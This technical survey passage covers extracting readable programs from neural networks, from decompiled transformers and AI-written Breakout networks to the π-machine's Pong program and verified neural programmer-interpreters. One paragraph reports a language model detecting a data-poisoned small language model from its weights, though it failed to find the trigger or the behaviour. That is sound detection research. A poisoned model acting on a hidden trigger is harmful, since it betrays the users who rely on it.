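| Tasks | Did the model work on longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
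| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

So working on longer inputs seems necessary for success but not sufficient. This link comes partly from the test itself, because the program also has to match the model on long inputs. A model that fails there in an irregular way will rarely have a short program that fails in the same way. When Huang and colleagues matched programs to models on training lengths only, they could decompile some of the models that fail on longer inputs, but not others.

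They regard these failures as a finding about transformers, since a model that relies on a patchwork of rules of thumb has no short program to find. That view is reasonable but inconvenient for anyone who needs a faithful account of a faulty network. A 90% match also allows the program to be wrong about the network on one input in ten, so it can't support a guarantee about rare cases.

Researchers can learn something about much larger transformers if they don't try to extract a general program. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that eight components were enough to reproduce a single prediction in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. The next prediction may use different components, so the result is closer to a log of one run than to code.

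### Networks written by language models

The most accurate translations from weights to Python come from networks that were already close to code. One is the Breakout network described earlier, which GPT-6 Astra wrote and two language models translated with no mismatches in 49,189 game states. Goworek and colleagues report that both translations described the same strategy. The first layer uses two units for the ball's direction and four more for its landing column, allowing for bounces. The second layer steers the paddle to that column. Neither language model found any connection to the bricks, because the network ignores them.

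The language models also translated weaker networks, including one by Claude Opus 4.5 that scored 1 at Breakout, and the translations again reproduced every move tested, including mistakes. So a network that plays badly can still be easy to decompile, as long as its weights encode explicit rules.

Large, sparse weights make it possible to extract code from a trained network. Suppose a network moves a paddle to catch a ball, and one unit multiplies the signed distance from the paddle to the ball's landing column by 1,000. If everything else combined contributes less than 100 to the choice of move, a difference of one column determines the move, and a reader can write `if landing > paddle: move right`. In a network trained by reinforcement learning, a move may depend on thousands of small contributions, none of them decisive, and writing out the condition for changing direction may take as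 much space as writing out the whole network.

Even among the written networks, the size of the weights affected which boards the translations hold for. Astra's decision units have weights of 200 to 1,000 and always switch fully on or off, so the translations hold even for boards that could never occur in a game. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a Breakout network with decision weights of only about 3, and the exact rules for that network hold only for boards that can occur.

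Astra did much worse on the trained networks for three new games, including the Whac-A-Mole network described earlier. It recovered the layout of each board but little of how the games worked. In one game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it, and Astra never identified the ship as the source of the bullets. In a shooting game, it found in only one of three attempts that "up" and "down" fire a weapon.

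Sparse weights are probably the main reason for the difference, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The two models that translated the Breakout network had the rules of the game and could analyse the weights with Python, although they could not run the network. For the new games, Astra had only a list of about 17,000 numbers and no tools. Goworek and colleagues report no attempt to decompile a trained network with the rules and Python available, so it is unclear how much these contributed. The two models did not need the rules for Astra's Breakout network, since they also translated it correctly when told nothing about the game.

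Models learned to write the Breakout strategy as code before they learned to express it in weights, which supports the view that these written networks are compiled programs. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could write a Breakout player in Python that scored 580, but the networks it wrote scored only about 31. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits, a task with no obvious rules, averaged only 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape.

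Goworek and colleagues also asked whether a language model could find hidden behaviour in small language models by reading their weights. Astra correctly picked out a model that had been poisoned throughout its training in all ten attempts, but it never identified the trigger phrase or what the poisoned model would do. This may be useful for flagging poisoned models, but it falls far short of extracting a program.

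### A discrete external memory

MIPS, the RASP decompiler and the Breakout translations all concern networks without an external memory. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) contains the clearest recent extraction from a network that has one. The network's controller moves around an unlimited grid of cells that each hold one symbol. At each step it reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol there and moves, usually to a neighbouring cell.

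The controller, a Differentiable Finite-State Transducer (DFST), is unusually simple. For each input symbol $x$ it has three matrices. It multiplies its hidden state $h$ by each of them to get the next hidden state $h'$ and two lists of scores, $s$ and $m$:

$$h' = A_x h, \quad s = B_x h, \quad m = C_x h$$

The largest entry of $s$ determines the symbol to write, and the largest entry of $m$ determines the move, so the external memory never contains a blend of symbols.

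Papazov and colleagues trained these controllers on records of a hand-written program running. The records include every symbol the program read or wrote and every move it made, but not its internal state. Twenty-five records of binary addition, with numbers of up to three digits, were enough to train controllers that added 5,000-digit numbers correctly in every test. In decimal, adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up entirely of 9s takes 50,070,010 steps, and successful controllers got every step right.

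One of two methods for extracting programs runs the controller on random inputs, collects its hidden vectors and joins any two within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. Each connected group becomes a state. If one symbol leads from a state to two different states, the method merges those two. If a merger causes a contradiction, the method halves $\varepsilon$ and starts again. In one example, the resulting machine stopped changing after 23 runs.

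The other method uses a version of the controller whose matrix columns are probability distributions over the next state or action. Further training with the penalty $1 - \|p\|^2$ pushes each distribution $p$ towards a single choice. The penalty is 0.5 for an even split between two options and zero when one option has probability 1. Taking the most probable option in each column then gives the program directly. Kurach and colleagues proposed a similar method in 2015. Here the method worked for binary arithmetic, but these controllers were harder to train and could not learn even small sets of decimal examples.

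Papazov and colleagues proved by induction over the steps that the extracted programs agree with the hand-written ones. They used proofs because they show that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of such machines, an input length up to which testing would be enough to establish agreement. GPT-6 Astra wrote the eight proofs, which cover binary and decimal arithmetic and a universal interpreter, and the researchers checked them. The interpreter reads a description of a Turing machine from the grid and simulates it. One controller for this task had only 4,335 parameters and learned from 75 records of five simulated machines, but the extracted program is proved correct for every binary Turing machine.

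These proofs compare the extracted program with the hand-written one. To draw a conclusion about the neural controller, one also has to assume that its hidden state always stays close to the matching state of the extracted program. For the controllers with probability distributions, the condition is

$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest lead that the right action has over its rivals when the hidden state is exact, $\varepsilon$ is the largest drift of the hidden state and $\rho$ is the largest rounding error in a score. With a lead of 0.9, a drift of 0.05 and a rounding error of 0.001, the controller must choose correctly, because 0.9 is more than 0.052. But the drift has to stay below that limit on inputs of every length, and the researchers support this by experiment only. Full equivalence between network and program, the highest of the four grades described earlier,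 therefore remains conditional.

Extraction from hidden vectors also leaves out any transition that never occurred in the sampled runs, which matters for counterfactual questions. If someone changes a symbol in the grid halfway through a calculation, the controller may reach a combination of state and symbol for which the extracted program has no rule. Reading the program directly from the probability columns avoids this because every combination has an entry.

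The training records also make the problem much easier than it is for an NTM. They show where the program reads and writes, so the learner only has to infer the hidden states behind those actions. Papazov and colleagues chose these records partly because of a 1967 theorem by Gold, which shows that no method can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone. They also had the hand-written programs to compare with. Someone who extracts an unknown algorithm has no such program, and has to specify what the algorithm should do before proving anything about it.

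The older systems show that such records aren't always necessary. Das and colleagues trained a system with a soft stack on labelled strings, and Kurach and colleagues trained one with a soft memory on inputs and outputs. But in all three systems with an external memory, each cell stores symbols or integers whose meaning the designers fixed in advance. An NTM's cells contain vectors in a code that the controller learns during training, and its heads can find a cell by comparing such vectors.

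Researchers are still developing NTMs, as *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) shows, but nobody seems to have published an automatic extraction from one. An extraction method would have to discretise the stored vectors and search keys as well as the hidden states, and round each weighting to a single cell. The associative-recall network would be a good test case because its stored codes are learned vectors of a kind that existing methods have not had to handle, and the swap test described earlier would quickly show whether the extracted program describes them correctly.

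## Fitting a separate functional program to observed behaviour

One can record what a network does and search for a short program that does the same, without using the internal states that extraction methods start from. The π-machine of Penkov and Ramamoorthy works this way. It treats the system as a black box, so the same method works on a pendulum, a person or a neural network.

The resulting program explains the network's behaviour but is not linked to its internal states, so the only evidence for the program is that it matches the recorded behaviour. In an extracted automaton, each state corresponds to a group of hidden vectors, and one can also check whether the grouping was right.

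### What the user supplies

The π-machine needs an observation trace, a recording of the system's state and action at each step. The user chooses which variables the program may use and can supply a detector that calculates each one from the raw data. For a video game, a detector might find the ball's position in each screen image. This choice of variables limits the explanation, so a program cannot use the ball's colour unless the user has included it.

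The user also decides what counts as a match by defining two error functions. One compares the program's action at each step with the recorded action, and the other compares the lengths of the two sequences. The loss of a program $\rho$ is

$$L(\rho) = e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n + e_{\text{length}}$$

where $e_t$ is the error in the action at step $t$, $e_{\text{length}}$ is the error in length, and $n$ is the number of steps in the shorter sequence.

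### Fitting constants and variables

The programs use the notation of LISP, a family of functional languages that put the function before its arguments. A program for a pendulum could look like this, with `x` for the angle, `v` for the angular velocity and two constants to be found:

```lisp
(accel (+ (* k1 x) (* k2 v)))
```

In all the experiments, the only arithmetic functions were vector addition, subtraction and scaling. These are pure functions, like the operations in a neural network, so backpropagation can calculate how each constant affects the loss. Suppose the program is `(accel (* k x))`, with `k` at −5 and `x` at 0.2, so it outputs −1. If the recorded acceleration is −2, the error is 1. Lowering `k` by 0.1 reduces the error by 0.02, so gradient descent lowers `k`.

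After each action, the π-machine loads the next state from the recording, not the state the program's own action would have produced. This keeps small errors from accumulating during fitting, but they can still accumulate when the program runs by itself.

Variables need different treatment, because there is no variable halfway between the ball's position and the opponent's for a program to use. The π-machine temporarily replaces the variable with a number that gradient descent can adjust. After each adjustment, it finds the variable in memory with the nearest value. Suppose the program uses the opponent's position, 75, while the ball is at 60. If gradient descent moves the number to 67, the ball's position is now nearer, so the π-machine switches to that variable and continues from 60.

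### Searching for the structure

The π-machine also has to find out which functions to combine. It uses A* search, a standard method for finding cheap paths, over syntax trees, which show which functions apply to which arguments. The cost of a candidate is

$$f(\rho) = L(\rho) + 10\,d + 5\,p + v$$

where $d$ is the depth of the tree, $p$ the number of constants and $v$ the number of variables.

The π-machine starts its search with an empty program. At each iteration it takes the candidate with the lowest score from the queue and returns it if it matches the recording closely enough. Otherwise it picks the constant or variable with the largest gradient and replaces it with a function call. Each argument can be a constant or a variable, so three functions with two arguments each give $3 \times 2^2 = 12$ new candidates. The π-machine fits them all in parallel and adds them to the queue.

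Adding one level and one constant to the program carries a penalty of 15. Because the loss is a sum over steps, the addition is worthwhile only if it reduces the average error per step by more than 0.15 on a recording of 100 steps, or by more than 1.5 on a recording of 10 steps. The preference for short programs is therefore weaker on long recordings.

The search may also miss the simplest program. A* is guaranteed to find the shortest path to a solution only if it never overestimates the remaining distance, and the loss, which serves as the estimate here, may be too high. The π-machine also expands only one part of each candidate.

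### Pendulums and blocks

Penkov and Ramamoorthy first tested the π-machine on simulated physics. They recorded a pendulum and a linear oscillator for one second each, at 100 steps per second. Both follow a law of the form $\ddot{x} = k_1 x + k_2 \dot{x}$. The π-machine found a correct program for each, in 18 iterations for the pendulum and 146 for the oscillator. At 0.6 seconds per iteration, that is about 11 and 88 seconds on one desktop computer. An earlier system by Schmidt and Lipson took about as long with 32 processor cores.

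The test was favourable to the π-machine, because the law is a sum of two scaled variables and it had both variables and both functions. It still had to find the right combination among about 17,000 possible programs with a tree depth of two.

In another experiment, people built towers of cubes in a simulated two-dimensional world. The actions were "pick" and "place", each with a location. If the program and the person performed the same kind of action, the error was the distance between the locations of their actions. Otherwise, it was a fixed maximum. The π-machine found a program for each of 300 demonstrations, after 67 iterations on average.

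One of these programs expressed "above" as `(+ loc [-0.05 1.17])`, meaning 1.17 units up and 0.05 to the side. The person presumably meant to put the cube straight on top, so the 0.05 is probably imprecise placement, but a program fitted to one demonstration can't separate the intended position from the error. Each program had to match only the demonstration it came from, so the 300 successes don't show how well the programs would describe other towers.

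### A program for a Pong player

The only neural network in these experiments was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns from screen images to estimate how much future score each possible move will bring. It had learned to play Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Penkov and Ramamoorthy recorded a single game, using detectors for the ball and both paddles, and asked how the network positions its paddle when the ball is on its side of the screen.

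The π-machine took 38 iterations, or about two minutes. Its second-best program was a proportional controller, which moves the paddle towards the ball with a strength proportional to the vertical distance between them. The best program was slightly different:

$$u = k_b\, b - k_p\, p, \qquad k_p \text{ slightly larger than } k_b$$

Here $u$ is the command, $b$ the height of the ball and $p$ the height of the paddle. Penkov and Ramamoorthy interpret the larger coefficient as a small amount of damping and conclude that the network had learned the dynamics of controlling the paddle.

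The formula does not fully support that conclusion, because damping normally depends on speed and the formula contains only positions. If $k_b$ is 1 and $k_p$ is 1.05, for example, the command is zero when the paddle is at $b/1.05$, so with the ball at height 100 the paddle settles at about 95. This offset could be part of the network's actual behaviour or an error in how the detectors measure the two positions.

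Over 100 games of Pong, an agent that followed the program scored 11.1 on average, better than the human score of 9.3 but well below the 18.9 of an optimised DQN. A game ends at 21 points and the score is the margin, so if both agents won every game, the DQN conceded about two points per game and the program about ten.

Penkov and Ramamoorthy attribute the difference to the detectors, which do not capture everything the network had learned to detect. The program's form may be just as important. Penkov (2019) explains in *Learning Structured Task Related Abstractions*, a fuller account of the π-machine, that its programs have no branches because gradients cannot flow through the condition that chooses between them. The programs also carry nothing over from one step to the next, so a program that has only the current positions cannot determine which way the ball is moving, whereas a standard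 DQN receives four successive screen images.

A score is also an indirect measure of fidelity, since two players can score the same with different moves. A direct measure is the share of states in a set $S$ in which both choose the same action. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses this measure to compare Atari-playing networks with readable substitutes. In Ms. Pac-Man, the substitute, a decision tree, played better than the trained network. Fitting a program can therefore produce a better player that is still an inaccurate description of the network. The measure also depends on which states are in $S$. If they all come from ordinary games, a high value is little evidence of agreement in unusual states.

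### What if the opponent were invisible?

The induced program can be used to predict how the Pong network would play if its opponent were invisible but still returned the ball. The program's formula contains the ball and the network's own paddle but not the opponent, so the program would make exactly the same moves.

Other Pong networks behave very differently. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents whose decisions they could read as a decision tree over objects and distances. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the height of that paddle and the height of the ball have a correlation above 99%.

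Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible. Their own agents fell to the level of random play, and so did ordinary deep networks trained on the normal game. Several DQNs had similar drops. When the researchers removed the opponent from the objects their agents could use and retrained them, the agents could play both versions.

In a recording of normal play, a network that follows the ball looks almost the same as one that follows the opponent. The table compares a simple program for each strategy, using made-up heights.

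| Situation | Ball | Opponent | Own paddle | Program that follows the ball | Program that follows the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play | 60 | 59 | 50 | Up | Up |
| Opponent stops after its shot | 60 | 30 | 50 | Up | Down |
| Opponent invisible | 60 | unknown | 50 | Up | Cannot tell |

The π-machine selected a program that uses the ball's position, although the opponent's position was also available. This choice is weak evidence about the network, because a program using the opponent's position would have the same complexity and a similar loss on a normal game. The 2017 network may really have followed the ball, but nobody seems to have tested it with an invisible opponent. The answer read from the program applies to the network only if the two also agree when the opponent is invisible, and the recording contains no such case.

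Looking at which parts of the screen influence the network doesn't help much. The importance maps that Delfosse and colleagues made for their deep agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a different network, which beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time but was influenced by almost nothing except its own paddle as the ball approached. The paper's explanation is that the game is deterministic, so the network needed little information from each image. Networks that are good at Pong may therefore have learned quite different strategies, and an explanation of one need not apply to another.

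Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue that the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly is to alter the game. They altered 17 Atari games by editing each game's memory while it ran, for example to stop the Pong opponent from moving after its shot. Most of the changes made the games simpler, but every type of agent they tested did significantly worse overall, so the problem is not limited to Pong.

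Even so, a readable program can suggest what to test. Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut by reading a decision tree, then confirmed it by changing the game.

### The case for local explanations

Penkov and Ramamoorthy write that it is possible to build on "locally valid program fragments" that give useful insight into a black box. They take this view from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who explain a classifier's decision by fitting a simple model to its behaviour near one input. Penkov and Ramamoorthy did not claim that their programs generalise.

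This is a reasonable defence if the user knows where the fragment is valid. An engineer who wants a rough idea of how the paddle moves in ordinary games can learn it from one line of code. The papers do not measure where the fragment stops being valid, though it would be fairly easy to run the network and the program on altered games and record where their actions begin to differ.

The π-machine papers give counterfactual questions and model checking as reasons for wanting a program, but in the experiments nobody altered a system to test a program's prediction or ran a model checker. For Pong, a model checker would also need a description of how the ball and the opponent move, because the induced program only chooses the paddle's action.

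They also never applied the π-machine to a memory-augmented network. Penkov's thesis suggests extracting symbolic programs from an NTM as future work, in much the same way as for the DQN. For the copying network, one could supply detectors for the head's position $h$ and for the end marker $m$, which is 1 when the marker arrives and 0 otherwise. If the network starts at cell 0 and the sequence is shorter than the memory, the next position is

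$$h' = (1 - m)(h + 1)$$

The head advances by one cell at each step and returns to cell 0 at the marker. The π-machine's three functions should be enough to express this, even without branches. But whoever chose $h$ and $m$ would already have understood most of the algorithm from the log. The formula also has the same weakness as the published pseudocode, because it returns the head to cell 0 whatever that cell contains.

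Algorithms with their own counters or conditions would require a richer language. Penkov proposes adding branches and letting a program call itself for the next step, which would make it as powerful as a finite automaton, or as a Turing machine if it also had access to a memory. He warns that searching such a large space of programs is hard, and recommends richer special-purpose languages as the next step.

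### Loops, conditions and learned detectors

Two follow-up papers addressed some of these limits. In *From explanation to synthesis*, Burke, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2019) recovered a program with loops and conditions from one demonstration, in which a robot inspected four coloured blocks in order and reversed direction whenever it reached a toy duck.

The method describes each movement as a proportional controller with a target position for the robot's joints. To narrow down the possible targets, it trains a neural network to predict movements from camera images and calculates which parts of the image affect the network's output. It then groups similar controllers to produce a sequence of symbols, which it simplifies into a program. An operator can check each target by looking at it. The method needed five controllers, while one that used general linear models needed 15.

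This method uses information from inside a network, but the program describes the demonstration. The network had no memory and could not have performed the whole task.

In *Learning Programmatically Structured Representations with Perceptor Gradients*, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2019) wrote the program by hand and trained a network to supply its variables from images, rather than fitting a program to observed behaviour. In one test, a standard control program had to balance a pole on a moving cart, using the cart's position, the pole's angle and the speed of each. The system came close to the maximum score after about 3,000 training iterations, while an ordinary network needed about 7,000.

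In this design, the readable program is the part of the system that chooses the actions, but its variables may not represent what they appear to. After a correction for scale and rotation, the learned position and angle closely matched the true values, but the two speeds did not. The control program could balance the pole without the speeds, so training did not require them to be accurate. Someone reading the program could therefore mistake these variables for the actual speeds.

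### Current methods

Language models can now propose whole programs, including branches and memory, so the search no longer has to build them one function at a time. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, ask a language model for many Python programs that might explain an agent's recorded actions. They then weight each program $\lambda$ by how well it fits the history $h$ of observations $o_i$ and actions $a_i$:

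$$p(\lambda \mid h) \propto p(\lambda)\prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

The action a program predicts gets probability $1 - \epsilon$, and the other actions share $\epsilon$ equally. With five possible actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a correct prediction contributes a factor of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.025. Each mistake therefore makes a program 36 times less likely relative to one that got that action right.

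Unlike returning a single best program, this approach can show the user when a recording fits more than one explanation. If one program follows the ball and another follows the opponent, and both fit the recording equally well, both keep their weight. Their predictions for an altered game would then differ. The user sees this disagreement only if the language model generates both programs.

Jha and colleagues tested the method on ten hand-written agents in a grid world, on agents driven by language models in a household simulator, and on people. Its predictions were up to 50% more accurate than those of other methods, and about as good as people's predictions of other people. These results concern predictions of an agent's next action, which a program can make well without matching how the agent decides.

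In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules from recordings of trained agents, using descriptive terms that the user defines. Their "activation rate" measures how well the rules for each action match what the agent does. A separate figure for each action is more useful than one average, which would hide the difference if the rules for a driving agent described its braking accurately and its turning badly.

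*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) fits a program to a single answer, even a wrong one. Given a grid puzzle and a reference program, a language model edits the program until it produces the answer that a person or machine actually gave. For grids of ten or more cells, the researchers accept a program whose output differs from that answer in up to two cells, unless another of the 15 programs they sample comes closer. Many different edits could lead to the same answer, so a match shows only that an edit is a possible explanation. Testing that explanation would require the solver's answers to further puzzles.

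In *The Shape of a Program*, Ghanem and Finkbeiner (2026) train a neural network to translate traces directly into programs. They represent each trace as a path through a space of states and summarise its shape with a "log-signature", which records the order of changes as well as their total. For example, moving one unit right and then one up ends at the same point as moving up and then right, but the log-signature distinguishes the two paths by their signed area, which is +½ for the first and −½ for the second. In almost every test, this encoding worked better than three more common ways of encoding traces, especially with little training data.

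Ghanem and Finkbeiner's traces come from programs in three small languages, so the original program is always available for comparison. The system often found a shorter program that reproduced the same traces. They use this to find redundant code, but a shorter program used to explain a network may leave out something the network does. Suppose the original program checks for a wall before each move, and no wall appeared in the recorded runs. A program without the check would be shorter and match every trace, but would fail if it reached a wall.

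## Training the network so that its program is explicit

The methods so far all analyze a network that has already been trained. Changing how the network is trained allows two other approaches. The first is to supervise the network's operations as well as its answers, so that it learns a procedure whose steps were named in advance. This has led to the closest thing to a verified neural controller, although the controller's weights are still unreadable. The second is to replace the neural controller with source code that gradient descent adjusts. The code is readable, but gradient descent often fails to find a program that works.

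### Learning from named steps

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a network on complete execution traces. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI) works in an environment such as a scratch pad, a grid of digits with movable pointers. It has a library of subprograms, each with its own learned vector, and a single LSTM that runs all of them. At each step the LSTM computes

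$$h_t = f_{\text{lstm}}(s_t, p_t, h_{t-1}), \quad r_t = f_{\text{end}}(h_t), \quad k_t = f_{\text{prog}}(h_t), \quad a_{t+1} = f_{\text{arg}}(h_t)$$

where $s_t$ encodes the current arguments and the values under the pointers, and $p_t$ is the vector of the current subprogram. The network calls the subprogram whose stored key best matches $k_t$ and passes it the arguments $a_{t+1}$. Once $r_t$ rises above 0.5, control returns to the caller. The caller's hidden state waits on a stack in the meantime, and the new subprogram starts with a hidden state of zeros.

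To add 96 and 125, the network begins with the rightmost column:

```
ADD
  ADD1                            # 6 + 5 = 11
    write 1 in the output row
    CARRY
      move the carry pointer left
      write 1 in the carry row
      move the carry pointer back
  LSHIFT
    move all four pointers left
```

The network trains on traces like this one and learns to predict each call. These traces contain more than the records that Papazov and colleagues used, which left out the program's internal state, but the network needs few of them. With eight traces of bubble sort on arrays of 20 numbers, an NPI sorted other arrays of that length almost perfectly, while an ordinary LSTM needed more than 250 examples to sort well. An NPI trained on additions of up to 20 digits was correct at every length the researchers tried, up to 3,000 digits.

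The library also makes an NPI more modular than an NTM. Reed and de Freitas added a program for finding the largest number by training two new vectors and freezing all the other weights. Accuracy on the older tasks didn't change.

A run of an NPI is easy to follow because every call has a name. But the names come from the people who wrote the traces, and the rule for when to call CARRY is still hidden in the LSTM's weights. The network can also depart from the procedure it was trained on. After training on 1,216 traces of bubble sort on up to 20 numbers, it began to fail at about 60 numbers, where its pointers took the wrong number of steps across the array. Bubble sort itself works for any number of items, so no one could have predicted this failure by reading the algorithm.

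### A proof that covers every length

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, removed this kind of error by changing only the traces. In the original addition traces, a single call to ADD handles every column in a loop, so its hidden state goes through more updates the longer the numbers are. In the new traces, ADD handles one column and then calls itself:

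```python
def add():
    if column_is_empty():
        return
    add1()
    lshift()
    add()
```

Each call starts with a hidden state of zeros, so only the scratch pad carries information from one column to the next. This makes the 5,000th column no harder than the fifth. Kant points out that a Neural Random-Access Machine can't do this, because its modules are fixed in advance and not learned.

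The researchers trained the network to perform bubble sort on arrays of at most two elements. With full recursion, it sorted all 30 test arrays at each length tried, up to 90 elements. Without recursion, it sorted 6.7% of arrays of three elements and none of eight. Making only the outermost loop recursive raised the figure for three elements to 23%, but the network still sorted no arrays of eight.

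Recursion also makes a proof possible. Let $P$ be the correct program, $M$ the trained network and $V$ the set of all sequences of inputs that can occur within one call. The claim to check is

$$\forall i \in V: \quad M(i) \Downarrow P(i)$$

which means that after each sequence, the network takes the same next step as the program. A recursive call runs for a small, limited number of steps, so $V$ is finite and one can run the network on all of it. If every call does the right thing, then by induction so does the whole run, however long it is. With a loop, $V$ would contain sequences of every length.

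The researchers constructed $V$ by starting with everything the network could observe at the beginning of the main program. They worked out what $P$ would do and what the network could observe next, and repeated this until nothing new appeared. This resembles the model checker's search described earlier. They then found a set of problems whose runs together include every sequence in $V$.

| Task | Training traces | Problems checked |
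|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, up to 3 digits | 20,181 sums |
| Topological sort (ordering a graph's vertices so that every arrow points forwards) | 6, graphs of 5 or 7 vertices | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4, arrays of 5 | 1 array of 10 |
| Bubble sort, modified version | 3, arrays of 6 or 7 | 1 array of 10 |

The trained networks matched $P$ on all of these problems. The figure for addition can be reconstructed by counting the possible cases for a call to ADD, which involves one column and the column to its left. Two columns have 100 × 100 combinations of digits, each with or without a carry from the right, which makes 20,000 cases. The leftmost column has nothing to its left and adds 181 more: 100 pairs of digits without an incoming carry, and 81 pairs of non-zero digits with one.

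A single array is enough for quicksort because the environment compares the numbers and gives the network only the yes-or-no results. In the original bubble sort, the network received the digits themselves as input, which made $V$ unmanageably large, so the proof is for a version in which the environment makes the comparisons. For both sorting tasks, the proof establishes that the network calls the right operations in the right order, assuming the comparisons are correct.

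It also assumes that $P$ is correct, that the environment carries out every move and write as described, and that $V$ is complete. The researchers derived $V$ by careful reasoning instead of generating it automatically, so a mistake there could leave a case unchecked. For addition, both numbers must have the same number of digits and no leading zeros, although a larger set of problems could remove these restrictions.

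The proof also covers some interventions. If someone changes a carry from 0 to 1 halfway through a sum, the next call to ADD gets the same input as it would from a real carry, so the network should usually continue as $P$ would. The proof doesn't cover a carry of 5, which never occurs in a valid sum.

This result comes closer to the highest grade of fidelity than any other described so far, and the researchers got it without reading any weights. But the method depends heavily on how the task is set up. An earlier version of the quicksort network generalised just as well in practice, but it used more functions and observations, and the researchers could not work out all the cases. They also had to write $P$ before they could generate any traces, and anyone who has $P$ could run it instead of the network. A network is more useful when its inputs are images or speech, but Cai and colleagues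 acknowledge that the number of cases would then be too large, and possibly infinite.

### Supervising only some of the operations

An NPI needs complete traces because its calls are discrete choices that gradients can't pass through, so training has to supply the right answer for every call. An NTM or a Neural Random-Access Machine is differentiable throughout, so it can learn from partial traces. *Training Neural Machines with Trace-Based Supervision* (Mirman, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2018) guides both machines with hints, such as which cell the read head should visit at a given step. The method adds a penalty to the usual loss when the machine departs from the hints. Examples without hints use only the usual loss.

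One of their tasks is to copy a sequence of bits and flip the third bit. Without hints, some NTMs overfitted and moved their heads chaotically. Others worked on longer sequences but made erratic reads and writes, and one of these read the third bit with less weight than the rest, for no clear reason. With hints about the read head on only 10% of the examples, training always produced an orderly solution in which the network wrote the sequence to memory and read it back in the same order. Hints generally improved convergence and generalisation for both machines, even when some were wrong.

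The program is still in the controller's weights, but a tidy log makes it much easier to guess. However, if training rewards the head for visiting certain cells, its visits to them are weaker evidence that the network depends on what it reads there. It is then more important to test this dependence by blanking the read vectors.

Hints also require someone to know roughly how a good solution would use the memory. *Improving Neural Program Synthesis with Inferred Execution Traces* (Shin, 2018) reduced the need for human traces by training a system to infer a trace from each input and output, and then a program from the trace. In Karel, a simple language for moving a robot around a grid, this raised accuracy from 77.12% to 81.3%.

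### How a differentiable interpreter learns source code

The trainable parameters of a differentiable interpreter are the program, and there is no neural controller. For each line, the parameters give a probability distribution over the possible instructions and over the registers they use. Bunel and colleagues' machine is a differentiable interpreter. They began training with a correct program, but training can also start with random probabilities.

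Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters*, write the update as

$$s^{(t+1)} = \sum_{p,i,o,a_1,a_2} [p^{(t)}{=}p]\,[i^{(p)}{=}i]\,[o^{(p)}{=}o]\,[a_1^{(p)}{=}a_1]\,[a_2^{(p)}{=}a_2]\;\eta\big(s^{(t)}, (o,i,a_1,a_2)\big)$$

Here $s^{(t)}$ is the state of the registers and memory, and $[x{=}n]$ is the probability that $x$ has the value $n$. The sum runs over the current line $p$, the instruction $i$, the output register $o$ and the argument registers $a_1$ and $a_2$. The function $\eta$ gives the state that would follow if the interpreter executed that one instruction.

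Suppose the interpreter is certain to be on line 1, which writes to register R3 and has R1 as its first argument. R1 contains 2 and R2 contains 3. The instruction is ADD with probability 0.7 and INC with probability 0.3. INC adds 1 to the first argument and ignores the second. The second argument is R2 with probability 0.9 and R1 with probability 0.1.

| Candidate | Probability | Result in R3 |
|---|---|---|
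| ADD R1 and R2 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 5 |
| ADD R1 and R1 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 4 |
| INC R1 | 0.30 | 3 |

After this step, R3 contains a distribution over three numbers. If the training example gives 5 as the answer, the loss is $-\ln 0.63$, or about 0.46. One step of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1 on the scores behind the probabilities, raises ADD to 0.81 and R2 to 0.92. The probability of 5 is then 0.74. As training continues, both choices approach certainty, and discretising the line gives

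```
R3 = ADD(R1, R2)
```

The examples have to be chosen carefully. If R2 contained 1, the correct answer would be 3, and both ADD and INC could produce it. Because INC gives 3 whichever register is the second argument, gradient descent on that example alone would move towards INC, which is the wrong instruction.

When training succeeds, the reader gets the whole program, with no controller left to interpret. However, the choice of programs is much narrower, because values must be integers in a fixed range and the number of lines and steps is limited. An NTM can keep a running average in a memory cell, as the one trained to predict bits may have done, but a language of small integers cannot express a running average directly.

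### Gradient descent against discrete solvers

Methods other than gradient descent can also produce source code. Gaunt designed TerpreT so that a user can describe an interpreter once and then search for the program in four ways: gradient descent, an integer linear program (which expresses the search as linear constraints on whole numbers), the logic solver Z3, and Sketch (a system that fills in the unknown constants of a partial program).

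The comparison covered twelve small tasks, most with five examples each. Sketch solved all twelve, Z3 and the linear program eight each, and gradient descent six, even with its best settings. These are five of the tasks:

| Task | Possible programs | Gradient descent, best settings | Gradient descent, all settings | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1 from a binary number (Turing machine) | $10^9$ | 25% | 2% | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
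| Add three bits (logic circuit) | $10^{13}$ | 0% | 0% | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
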